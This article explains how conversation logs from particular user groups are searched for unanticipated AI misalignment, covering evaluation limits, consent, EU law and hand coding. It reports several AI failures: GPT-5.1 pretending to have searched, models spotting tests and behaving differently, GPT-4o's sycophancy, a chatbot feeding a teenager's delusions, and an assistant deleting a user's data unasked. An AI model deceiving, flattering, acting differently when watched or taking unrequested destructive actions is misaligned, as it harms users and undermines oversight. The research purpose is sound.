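# Mining conversation logs from specific groups of users to discover unanticipated AI misalignment

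## What conversation logs can show that lab tests miss

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude store many of the conversations people have with them. These companies, and outside researchers who obtain the logs, search them for harmful or unintended behaviour that nobody had written a test to catch. Some of these searches focus on particular groups of users, such as people in a mental health crisis or software developers, because a failure that is common in a small group can be hard to notice in an average over all conversations.

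Researchers look for misalignment in deployment logs, which are stored records of real interactions with a released AI system. A log includes the messages, the model's calls to tools such as a web browser, and any feedback the user gave. Misalignment is model behaviour that departs from what the developer intends or from the interests of the people the model serves. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its intentions in a document called the Model Spec, which its researchers can check conversations against. Analysts have to infer users' interests because there is no such document for them.

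An unanticipated failure is a kind of misalignment that had no test or category when someone found it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes one that appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, which OpenAI's researchers call calculator hacking. A user group is a set of users who share a feature that may change how a model behaves towards them or how its behaviour affects them. A lab evaluation is a test, usually run before release, that uses prompts someone wrote or selected for the purpose.

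### Where lab evaluations fall short

A lab can test only for failures that someone has thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that people use these systems in too many ways for test designers to foresee everything that could go wrong. It gives this as one reason why testing before release often fails to predict behaviour in real use. It cites a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models did. The review infers that some harms surface only in deployment. That goes slightly further than the study does, since its researchers measured the extra errors, and a lab could have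 done the same if someone had thought to test for them.

Tests also use unusual prompts, usually because a safety team has collected or invented the requests most likely to make a model fail. This is a sensible way to examine a rare and severe danger, but it is a poor guide to how often the model will fail on ordinary requests. Williams and colleagues checked one such test set at OpenAI, made up of real prompts that had previously drawn bad responses. They looked at types of forbidden content that had become at least 1.5 times more or less common in actual use from one model to the next. The test set predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The comparison rests on few cases because the test set covers only nine types of content. Its prompts also came from real users, so invented prompts could do worse.

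A further difficulty is that models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a collection of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so that 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect separation. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial model families the newest model did best. OpenAI's own figures are starker. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from every kind of lab evaluation as tests, against 5.4% of real conversations. Format gave most of them away: exam-style questions, or a request to produce a file called solution.py. (Replaying real conversations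 with a new model removes most of these cues.)

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence for that is weaker. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning raised the possibility of a test, and in 39% of those where it did not. If that pattern held generally, tests would make models look safer than they are. But this is a correlation within one benchmark, and the same study found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model carried out a hazardous pour even though it had written in its reasoning that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in an evaluation.

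Many lab tests also score a single reply to a single message, so they miss some failures that take longer to develop. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. The model may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. By 2026, OpenAI was also working on risks that emerge across separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a later request may look harmless without the context of an earlier one.

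Public data show the same thing on a smaller scale. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote rules against chatbot behaviour that fosters unhealthy attachment, such as flattery or claims to have a human life. They then searched WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for cases in which the first reply followed the rules and a later one broke them. They found 229, all between two and five turns long, and had 16 newer models write their own replies at each turn. Every model that they had also tested on opening messages broke at least one rule in a larger share of these conversations than of the opening messages. This is partly because more replies give more chances to break a rule, but that less easily explains why the models' ranking changed. Claude Opus 4.6 came sixth on opening messages and fourteenth on the longer conversations, largely because it flattered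 users and imitated human speech far more often in the later turns, which a developer who tested only first replies would have missed.

Some researchers have built lab tests that cover longer conversations. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an automated system played psychologically vulnerable users and scored whole conversations. This revealed risks that changed from turn to turn, which a single-reply test would be unlikely to show. But a simulated user can't act on the advice outside the conversation and find that it goes wrong. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, gives the example of a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data, which could have meant certain cells or entire rows. ChatGPT chose rows without asking or making a backup. The user ran the macro, then reported that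 it had deleted all their data. The fault would have been hard to spot from ChatGPT's reply alone, because the evidence was in the user's next message.

### How an average hides a small group

Suppose that a group of users supplies 0.1% of all conversations with an assistant, and that a certain failure occurs in 5% of the group's conversations and nowhere else. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any small group. The rate over all traffic is

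0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 5 per 100,000 conversations.

Suppose a group of users accounts for 0.1% of conversations, and a failure occurs only in that group, in 5% of its conversations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about ten from the group and an average of 0.5 cases of the failure, with about a 61% chance of containing none. A sample of 2,000 conversations from the group alone would contain an average of 100 cases.

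| Sample | Conversations from the group | Expected cases of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2,000,000 at random | 2,000 | 100 |
| 2,000 from the group | 2,000 | 100 |

A random sample has to be a thousand times larger than the small targeted one to match it. Big developers have enough conversations to draw large samples. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, in which a failure at this rate would appear about 65 times. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of the company's replay method at about one case in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests and targeted analysis for anything rarer. A big developer can therefore still find the failure in a random sample despite dilution, but an outside researcher with a few thousand conversations doesn't have enough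 data to do so reliably.

Besides collecting a large enough sample, somebody has to notice the cases. Sixty-five bad conversations scattered among 1.3 million look like unrelated accidents, especially when no category for them exists, whereas a hundred among 2,000 conversations from similar people are much easier to recognise as one problem. Changes over time are also hard to see in the full set of logs. If a new model doubled the failure rate within the group from 5% to 10%, the overall rate would rise from 5 to 10 per 100,000, and a dashboard of average user satisfaction would barely change.

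All of this assumes that the analyst has picked the right group and can find its conversations. A sample from the wrong group would contain no cases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented case of a failure that passed a developer's tests and was discovered in use. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty or their welfare. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

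Before the release, OpenAI used standard test sets to measure the model's performance in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Its safety tests checked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. Staff experts also spent time talking to the model, and a small share of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage. OpenAI reports that the test-set results "generally looked good" and that users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the test-set and A/B results, despite the experts' misgivings.

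The A/B test counted in favour of releasing the sycophantic model because it measured user approval, and people often like agreement. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on a similar kind of feedback, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Meanwhile, users had been posting examples online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes complaints that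 the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Some users reported worse answers to quantitative questions. Others were plainly provoking the model to see what it would say, so the posts are poor evidence of how often such replies occurred in normal use.

Sycophancy was only partly an unanticipated failure. The Model Spec already discouraged it, and OpenAI says that staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI was less prepared for a change in how people used ChatGPT. They had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and OpenAI had not made this use a main focus of its safety work.

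Dai and colleagues argue that GPT‑4o's sycophancy came to light because it seemed to affect everyone, so many people could check it for themselves, and because the examples were funny or alarming enough to share. A failure confined to a small group has neither advantage. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reports 500 million weekly users. A group of 0.1% of them would have been half a million people, but still too few to shift an average rating. If its members were in crisis, they might not have posted their conversations publicly or seen anything wrong with a reply that agreed with them.

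The episode is good evidence that real use reveals problems that tests miss, but weaker evidence for searching logs. OpenAI credits its monitoring of early usage and user feedback with revealing the problem, and neither of its accounts describes a systematic search through conversations. The main reason for such a search is to find failures that nobody complains about in public.

### What a log leaves out

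A log records what the user and the model wrote and did during the conversation, but seldom what happened next. The user with the Excel macro came back and explained, but a user who follows bad medical advice and never mentions it again may leave the same log as one who ignored it. Huang and colleagues therefore treat a broken rule as a sign of behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not as a demonstrated harm. When a distressed user's mood worsens over an evening of messages, a reader cannot tell from the log alone whether the model made it worse or something else did.

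Logs also cover only people who used the system, and not all of them, because developers leave out some accounts and some users withhold their data. The assistant's behaviour can still harm people who aren't in the logs. In another conversation Sheahan describes, the assistant repeatedly helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry, and complied with requests for increasingly harsh tactics. The log contained nothing from the girl, and an AI judge, a language model that checks conversations for misbehaviour, flagged the exchange because the user was growing anxious about whether she would reply.

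## Choosing a group and obtaining its conversations with consent

An analyst searching deployment logs must first decide whose conversations to examine. Few users say that they are in a mental health crisis or write software for a living, so the analyst has to choose a sign of group membership that appears in the records. The sign may be something users report about themselves, the topic or language of a conversation, the product they used, or an already known harm. Any of these signs will include some people outside the group and miss some of its members.

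### How definitions of a group go wrong

The most direct sign that a user belongs to a group is the user's own report. A user may mention a diagnosis or an occupation to the assistant, or answer a researcher's questionnaire. But many users have no reason to share these details, and a few may make them up. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that some users responded to refusals with pressure, including emotional appeals and claims of authority. An analyst who believed every claim of authority would put some of these users in the wrong group.

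Conversations are easier to find by topic, but the result depends heavily on the search method. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, looked for requests for fiction among 573,453 English-language conversations in WildChat. A search for "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene" returned 200,334 conversations, and a language model that read the opening exchanges picked out 195,271, but the two sets overlapped by only about half. The keyword search returned requests for computer code, because of the word "script", and missed the many requests for stories that used none of the four words. When the researchers labelled 300 conversations by hand, they found that the model had identified 94% of the requests for fiction but only 69% of the sexually explicit ones. They also agreed with one another less often about what was explicit, so part of the problem was that the category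 is hard to define.

Even an accurate topic label doesn't show who had the conversation. A novelist and a suicidal teenager can ask the same question about an overdose. A few people may also supply most of the conversations on a topic. Among WildChat users who requested fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction in the dataset fell from 34% to 7.1%.

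Language is easy to detect, but analysts often use it to exclude data. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal disclosures in WildChat, kept only English conversations because its tools were built for English, so it could not have found a problem confined to Vietnamese speakers. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) dropped any IP address linked to more than three languages, countries or states, because many people were probably sharing it. This rule would also remove a translator who works in four languages.

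The product a person uses can serve as a proxy for their occupation. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, are an obvious sample of software developers, though developers also use the ordinary chat service. Shao and colleagues studied only ordinary chats, and about 18% of the chats in which Claude taught the user something were about software development. A sample of personal accounts also misses people who write code on an employer's account.

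An analyst can instead start with people who have already been harmed. SPIRALS, a Stanford project on psychological risks, asks visitors to its website whether they have had a harmful experience with a chatbot and lets them attach the transcripts. These transcripts should contain many failures, but the group leaves out people who never recognised the harm and people who had similar conversations without being harmed. The transcripts can therefore show how a failure unfolds but provide little evidence of how common it is.

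Some groups can't be formed unless the data link each person's conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson could sort users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot by how many days they were active, because Microsoft identifies them through logins and cookies. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations from a chatbot demonstration site, has no user identifiers or timestamps, according to *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals. Researchers therefore can't use it to pick out heavy users or follow one person's decline over several evenings.

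### When the label is itself an intrusion

To find users who may be suicidal, a provider has to run a classifier over everyone's messages and mark some of them. The mark is health information that the person never supplied, probably doesn't know about, and can't correct if it is wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists this kind of inference among the privacy harms that the company's data releases must prevent. An outsider should not be able to work out that a particular person has a serious medical condition, even if it isn't stated in the data.

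Such labels can also rest on very little evidence. In *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the 2025 chat histories of 82 volunteers. It flagged 73.2% of them for over-relying on AI to manage their emotional and professional lives. This figure is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers took exactly three "red flags" from each history, so every volunteer had to receive some, and they instructed the model to use a witty and slightly ruthless tone. That suits a playful report the volunteer requested, but a company that stored the same labels with its customers' accounts would be keeping a psychological judgment of each customer.

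Analysts can reduce the intrusion by labelling conversations instead of accounts and deleting the labels after counting them. However, they then cannot follow a person over time, so they would miss some of the failures that develop slowly.

### Five routes to the conversations

Having chosen a group, the analyst needs its conversations, and the available routes differ in how much they reveal.

| Route | What the analyst sees | Who agreed | Who is missing |
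|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's own logs | Full conversations or summaries, sometimes with the model's private reasoning | Users, by accepting the provider's terms | Users of other providers, and accounts the provider excludes |
| An opt-in public dataset | Full conversations | Users who accepted publication | People who would not publish their chats |
| Donated chat exports | Whatever the donors leave in | Volunteers | People who fear judgement or can't export their chats |
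| A study the provider runs for outsiders | Descriptions of clusters, and counts | Users, by accepting the provider's terms | As for the provider's logs, plus any cluster below a minimum size |
| Records held elsewhere | What a clinician wrote or a relative found | Sometimes the patient, sometimes nobody | People whose chatbot use nobody recorded |

Providers have by far the best access to users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) estimated failure rates from at least roughly 200,000 ChatGPT conversations for each of five OpenAI models, using an AI judge that could read the models' private reasoning as well as their replies. They acknowledge that outside evaluators generally can't get this evidence because the conversations are private. Outside researchers can sometimes gain access by working at the company temporarily.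 Hicke, a Cornell researcher, studied 812,650 Copilot conversations from 11,905 users during an internship at Microsoft. Microsoft could not release those conversations, so Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat to let others check the method.

Even inside a company, staff access to user conversations depends on the purpose of the analysis. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes two versions of its analysis tool. The research version gives employees no access to raw conversations. A separate safety version produces results that a small number of authorised staff can trace to individual accounts.

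For researchers outside AI companies, the main substitute for company logs is *WildChat* (2024). Its researchers offered the public free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect the transcripts, and gathered a million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, ran two chatbots, one using GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Users needed no account. The first release covers April 2023 to May 2024. It includes a scrambled version of each user's internet address and an estimate of their country and region, which researchers can use to group conversations that probably came from one person. This grouping is unreliable because a household may share an address and one person may use several. Gupta and colleagues reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users by merging those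 in the same region that sent near-identical prompts.

WildChat's free service attracted an unusual mix of users. Hugging Face draws technically minded visitors, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that the lack of a login also drew people from countries where ChatGPT is banned and people testing how far the model would go. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat use resembled that of Copilot's most active users. The data are also ageing, and most conversations are short. About 67% of those that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. They still found WildChat a useful guide to failure rates in ordinary chat, but a much weaker one for tasks that involve tools.

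Donated exports solve some of these problems. Most providers let users download their history, so a donor can supply a year of natural conversations from a mainstream product. Fang and colleagues collected 48,495 conversations through AI-Wrapped, a website that gave each donor an entertaining report in return. Donors uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories and could delete anything before processing. Software then removed names, places and contact details, and an OpenAI model analysed the rest under an agreement that OpenAI would retain nothing.

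AI-Wrapped can't detect misalignment, however, because the researchers analysed only what the users wrote. These messages may show that someone relied on a chatbot for therapy, but not whether the chatbot responded well. The design could be changed to keep the replies, but the bias in who donated would be harder to fix. The donors came through social media and were mostly young and well educated. Some worried about being judged, even though the researchers stored no transcripts. People with the most to hide, who may include those in the worst trouble, are probably the least likely to take part.

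### Records held outside the AI companies

Psychiatric researchers in Denmark searched clinical notes instead of chat logs. The notes covered all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025, and numbered more than 10.7 million. A search for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read each note independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged the notes on 38 patients to be compatible with harm from chatbot use. Delusions were the main problem in 11 of these cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to relieve loneliness or learn about their condition.

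Dividing the 38 cases by 53,974 would not give a true rate, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search could find only what they had chosen to write down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, calls the cases the tip of the iceberg in *New research*, Aarhus University's announcement of the findings. He also thinks that growing awareness among staff explains part of the increase in such notes over time. The notes also do not establish that chatbots caused the harm, since nobody knows how these patients would have fared without chatbots.

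The larger gap for a misalignment search is that the notes don't contain the chats. A patient with an eating disorder may have used a chatbot to count calories, but a clinician's sentence about it won't show whether the chatbot encouraged starvation or tried to discourage it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, points out that some patients admit to using a chatbot without disclosing what they told it. The notes are more useful for choosing whose logs to study. They give researchers reason to include people with eating disorders or obsessive checking, as well as people with delusions, who have had most of the publicity.

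Occasionally both a patient's clinical record and their chat log are available. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at an emergency department with insomnia, delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, it suggested that she had supernatural powers. Those replies clearly show the model behaving badly, but their role in her illness is less clear because she also had a fever and doctors investigated physical causes.

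### The Anthropic Insights pilot

In August 2026 Anthropic described a pilot in which external researchers studied Claude conversations without reading any of them. Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data (Anthropic, 2026). The partners were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab (which includes Shao and colleagues), Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic already had relationships with all three.

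Each team wrote questions about each conversation, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point. Claude answered them for a random sample of about 250,000 conversations per team, all from April and May 2026. The Stanford and Oxford samples came from Claude.ai, the chat service, and the METR sample came from Claude Code. Anthropic Insights, the tool formerly called Clio, then counted the answers or grouped similar ones into clusters. The teams received descriptions of the clusters and the number of conversations in each, while the conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried to identify users from the results and failed.

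Anthropic had a contractual right to review the partners' work for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The partners were otherwise free to publish, including findings that embarrassed the company. Of these grounds for review, accuracy can be interpreted most broadly. Anthropic did request corrections to the write-ups, which it says concerned descriptions of its tool's methods.

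The company had more influence earlier on. Its staff helped to word the questions, checked the proposals for legal risk and inspected every cluster before release. They altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of each team's open-ended clusters, which covered between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations, usually because a cluster described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. It is sensible not to publish such instructions, but the model also failed in those conversations, so outsiders looking for misalignment would lose some of the evidence they most wanted.

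The teams also had difficulty writing questions about conversations that nobody could read. They practised on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. Shao and colleagues first tried each question on ten conversations and found that Claude's labels matched their own 56% of the time. They reworded the questions until all the labels on those ten matched, which is weak evidence of how the questions would perform on other conversations. Some questions that had worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withdrew one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording was at fault.

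Shao and colleagues came closest to measuring how often Claude fails. They found friction, meaning anything that slows a user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. Claude started it in 38.6% of those cases, or about 19% of all conversations, mostly by reaching the limits of its abilities. Users started it in 19.4% of the cases, and in the remaining 42% Claude misread an unclear request. These figures are weak evidence about misalignment because friction includes requests for clarification, which may be what a good assistant should make. The breakdown by source also comes from clusters of free-text answers, which Anthropic advises against using to measure how common a behaviour is.

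Other headline figures from the Stanford study are also lower when calculated over the whole sample. Claude taught the user something in 67% of the conversations that passed a filter for learning, or about 47% of the whole sample. Anthropic's summary reports that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential work, meaning tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. Shao and colleagues give 56%, but only of conversations that contained a task. A third of the sample contained no task, so the overall share is about 37%.

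The other two teams had only early results. Oxford found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. The causation could run either way, since a cheerful user may well draw a warmer reply. A pleased user is also poor evidence that the model behaved well, as the GPT-4o episode showed. In METR's preliminary results, newer models saved developers more time, based on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI. Those estimates correlated with real completion times in an earlier study.

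None of the teams set out to find an unanticipated failure in a small group, and their samples would have made it hard. A group that supplies 0.1% of conversations would contribute about 250 of the 250,000. Those would be spread over several clusters, and Anthropic drops clusters that are too small. When Shao and colleagues compared countries, only 19 had the 2,000 conversations they required. For an outside team to study people in crisis, Anthropic would have to label which of its users are in crisis and then draw a sample of them.

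### What users agreed to

The pilot covered Free, Pro and Max accounts and left out business customers. For the Claude Code sample, Anthropic chose users who had opted in to letting it use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the two Claude.ai samples.

How well an opt-in shows consent depends on how the company asked. When Anthropic began asking consumers in August 2025 whether it could train on their chats, the notice to existing users had the switch already turned on. At that time, ChatGPT's consumer plans and Google's Gemini app also used adults' chats for training unless the user changed a setting, while all three companies excluded business customers' data by default. Companies could still check conversations for abuse after a user turned the setting off. Permission to train on conversations also does not imply permission to study them, since someone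 might be happy to help improve a coding tool but object to psychologists analysing their mood.

WildChat's users consented more actively, since they had to accept twice and the second notice stated plainly that their data might be published or shared. Gupta and colleagues still wonder how many users read it or understood the consequences. Someone who accepted in 2023 for free access to GPT-4 could hardly have foreseen that researchers would label their erotica and publish the labels three years later.

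Research ethics boards, which review studies of people, don't fill this gap consistently. MIT's board approved AI-Wrapped, which had 82 volunteers. Gupta and colleagues did not ask their university's board to review their study of more than half a million conversations, because the data were already public. Microsoft's own ethics, privacy and compliance staff approved the Copilot study. In Denmark, the region's legal office approved the search of psychiatric notes and waived patients' consent. Danish law exempts studies that use only health records from ethics board approval. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that Østergaard has also called for clinicians to publish individual cases with patients' consent. Consent matters more for a case report than for a count of 38, because a case report describes one recognisable person.

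### What EU law requires

By default, Article 9 of the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation, and data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that it extends to information that reveals such facts indirectly. The ban would therefore probably cover a classifier's guess that a user is suicidal.

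Anyone who wants to process such data needs one of ten exceptions, as well as one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6. The simplest exception is explicit consent for a specified purpose. Another allows scientific research, but only on the basis of an EU or national law that is proportionate and includes safeguards. A similar one covers public health. The exception for protecting someone's vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, so it would not cover a suicidal user who is able to consent. A company's "legitimate interests", a common ground for handling ordinary personal data, are not among the exceptions.

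The regulation also requires that people give consent freely, for a specific purpose, and by a clear action. Its introductory recitals rule out pre-ticked boxes. By that standard, a training setting that a company turns on by default does not count as consent, and the company would need another legal ground. Users may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

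Withdrawal works only while somebody still controls the data. AI-Wrapped let donors remove conversations before the analysis and kept no transcripts afterwards. WildChat deleted more personal details after other researchers found some, but it can't recall the copies people had already downloaded. Withdrawing consent also doesn't make earlier lawful processing unlawful, and the regulation lets researchers refuse to erase data if erasing it would seriously impair their work.

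The regulation does not apply to truly anonymous information. This exemption can cover the counts and descriptions that a tool such as Anthropic Insights produces, but not the earlier step in which a model reads identifiable people's conversations.

### People who cannot consent

Children are hard to protect and to study. WildChat had no accounts, so it had no record of users' ages. Fang and colleagues admitted only adults, which is cautious but excludes a group that may be at particular risk. Aquilina cites a survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in which 25% had used chatbots for mental health support. Where an online service relies on consent, EU law requires a parent's authorisation for children under 16, though member states may lower that age to 13. A teenager hiding a relationship with a chatbot is unlikely to ask a parent for that authorisation.

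The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, but member states may choose to, and Denmark does so for ten years after death. Elsewhere, relatives who hold a dead person's phone may be able to give researchers the whole log. After a suicide, that log could be the best evidence of how a model behaved. It may also contain things the person would not have wanted their family to read, and it will usually name people who are still alive.

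Living users' logs also contain information about third parties. *Trust No Bot* reports that some WildChat users revealed identifiable details about other people, and it changes names and other personal details in the examples it prints. A user's agreement to publish their own troubles does not cover a sister's diagnosis. EU data protection law exempts purely personal activity, so the user can probably type the diagnosis into a chatbot lawfully, but the exemption does not cover the company that stores the message or the researcher who downloads it.

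### Whether to read logs without specific consent

The main argument for doing so is that asking for consent excludes the people whose conversations matter most. Someone whose delusions a chatbot is feeding may see nothing to report. Even AI-Wrapped's volunteers, who were willing to hand over their history in return for an amusing summary, worried about being judged. If a failure is hurting a small group that doesn't complain, the provider may be the only one able to find it, and the harm continues while nobody looks. Medical researchers already accept a version of this argument. The Danish researchers could not have searched 10.7 million notes if every patient had needed to sign, and a search limited to patients who agreed would have missed some of the 38.

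However, people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, often because they believe nobody is reading. If they learn otherwise, some will stop, and those in crisis could lose an outlet or move to a service with weaker safeguards. Preventing harm would also justify reading every conversation indefinitely, and the company that gives this reason also profits from knowing its customers better. Hospital researchers work under rules that an outside body can enforce, whereas a provider searching its own logs largely decides what to look for and publish.

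The objection is strongest when a person reads the conversation or when the result can be traced to an account. It is weaker when a model reads the conversations and reports only large totals, which is roughly how the research version of Anthropic's tool works. But totals can't show whether a failure is real. Anthropic warns that its clusters are not validated findings and that their descriptions tend to give the worst interpretation, so someone eventually has to read the conversations behind them. A provider could scan conversations by machine without asking, then seek permission from the few users whose chats a person needs to read. Some would refuse, and others would be too ill to answer, but the provider would be asking hundreds of people about a specific problem instead of relying on a setting that millions never noticed.

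## Coding conversations by hand

An analyst who has permission to read a set of conversations can look for failures by reading closely and labelling what happens, which social scientists call qualitative coding. A code is a defined label for a message or conversation, such as "the assistant claims to have feelings", and a codebook is the full set of codes with their rules and examples. The method suits unanticipated failures because readers can start without any categories. But it is slow, and careful readers often disagree.

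### From open reading to a codebook

Coding starts with several people reading a sample of the conversations without a fixed list of labels and noting whatever seems important. In a search for misalignment, that would include replies that seem false, careless, manipulative or odd. The readers then compare notes and turn recurring observations into draft codes. They may also borrow codes from earlier research. *Attempting rigour and replicability in thematic analysis of qualitative research data*, a case study of codebook development, describes a team that took its preliminary codes from the literature, a survey and a first reading of its interviews, then revised them many times. Borrowed codes save work, but they can steer readers towards failures that are already known.

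Each code needs a definition that a second person would apply in the same way. The definition lists what to include and exclude, and gives an example of a message that matches and one that resembles a match but isn't. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, wrote a codebook of such definitions to study chatbot users who developed delusions. Their code for delusional thinking covers apparently sincere belief in things that are impossible or extremely implausible. It excludes fiction, jokes and widely held beliefs such as astrology and the common religions.

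Negative examples settle hard cases, but they also limit what a study can find. For the code "the assistant facilitates or suggests self-harm", one negative example is a reply telling a user that they can legally stop taking their medication unless a court has ordered them to take it. Moore and colleagues reasoned that stopping medication is not clearly harmful without more context. That is defensible, but it means this code would miss some of the replies that GPT-4o users complained about in April 2025.

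Two or more people then label the same messages without seeing one another's answers. When they disagree, they work out whether someone made a mistake or the definition was unclear, rewrite the definition if necessary, and try again on new messages. A majority vote or a third reader can settle any remaining disagreements.

Coders should measure their agreement before they discuss their labels. In *Placement educators’ perspectives of international social work students’ sociopragmatic communication skills*, coders labelled 20 quotations at four levels of detail and at first agreed on 55% to 75% of them, depending on the level. They agreed on all of them after discussion, but that figure doesn't measure how consistently they labelled the quotations independently.

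Open reading usually stops when new material yields no new codes, a point researchers call saturation. *LGBTQ+ Youth's Identity Development in the Context of Peer Victimization* found no new codes after the fifteenth transcript and stopped after the twentieth. This is reasonable for common themes but not for rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of conversations, five more transcripts have a 95% chance of containing no case of it (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). A reader would need to read about 300 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

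### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of messages that two coders label the same way. It is misleading when a code is rare, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Suppose that two coders read 100 messages, agree on 90 of them, and each mark 15 as positive. Their labels must then fall as follows:

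| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 10 | 5 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 80 |

If each coder had assigned 15 positive labels at random, both would say "yes" to a given message with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and "no" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

Now suppose that each coder marks only five messages, with no overlap. They still agree on 90 of the 100, but chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is about −0.05. Reporting only "90% agreement" would hide that they never marked the same message. This matters for misalignment because the most serious failures are usually rare.

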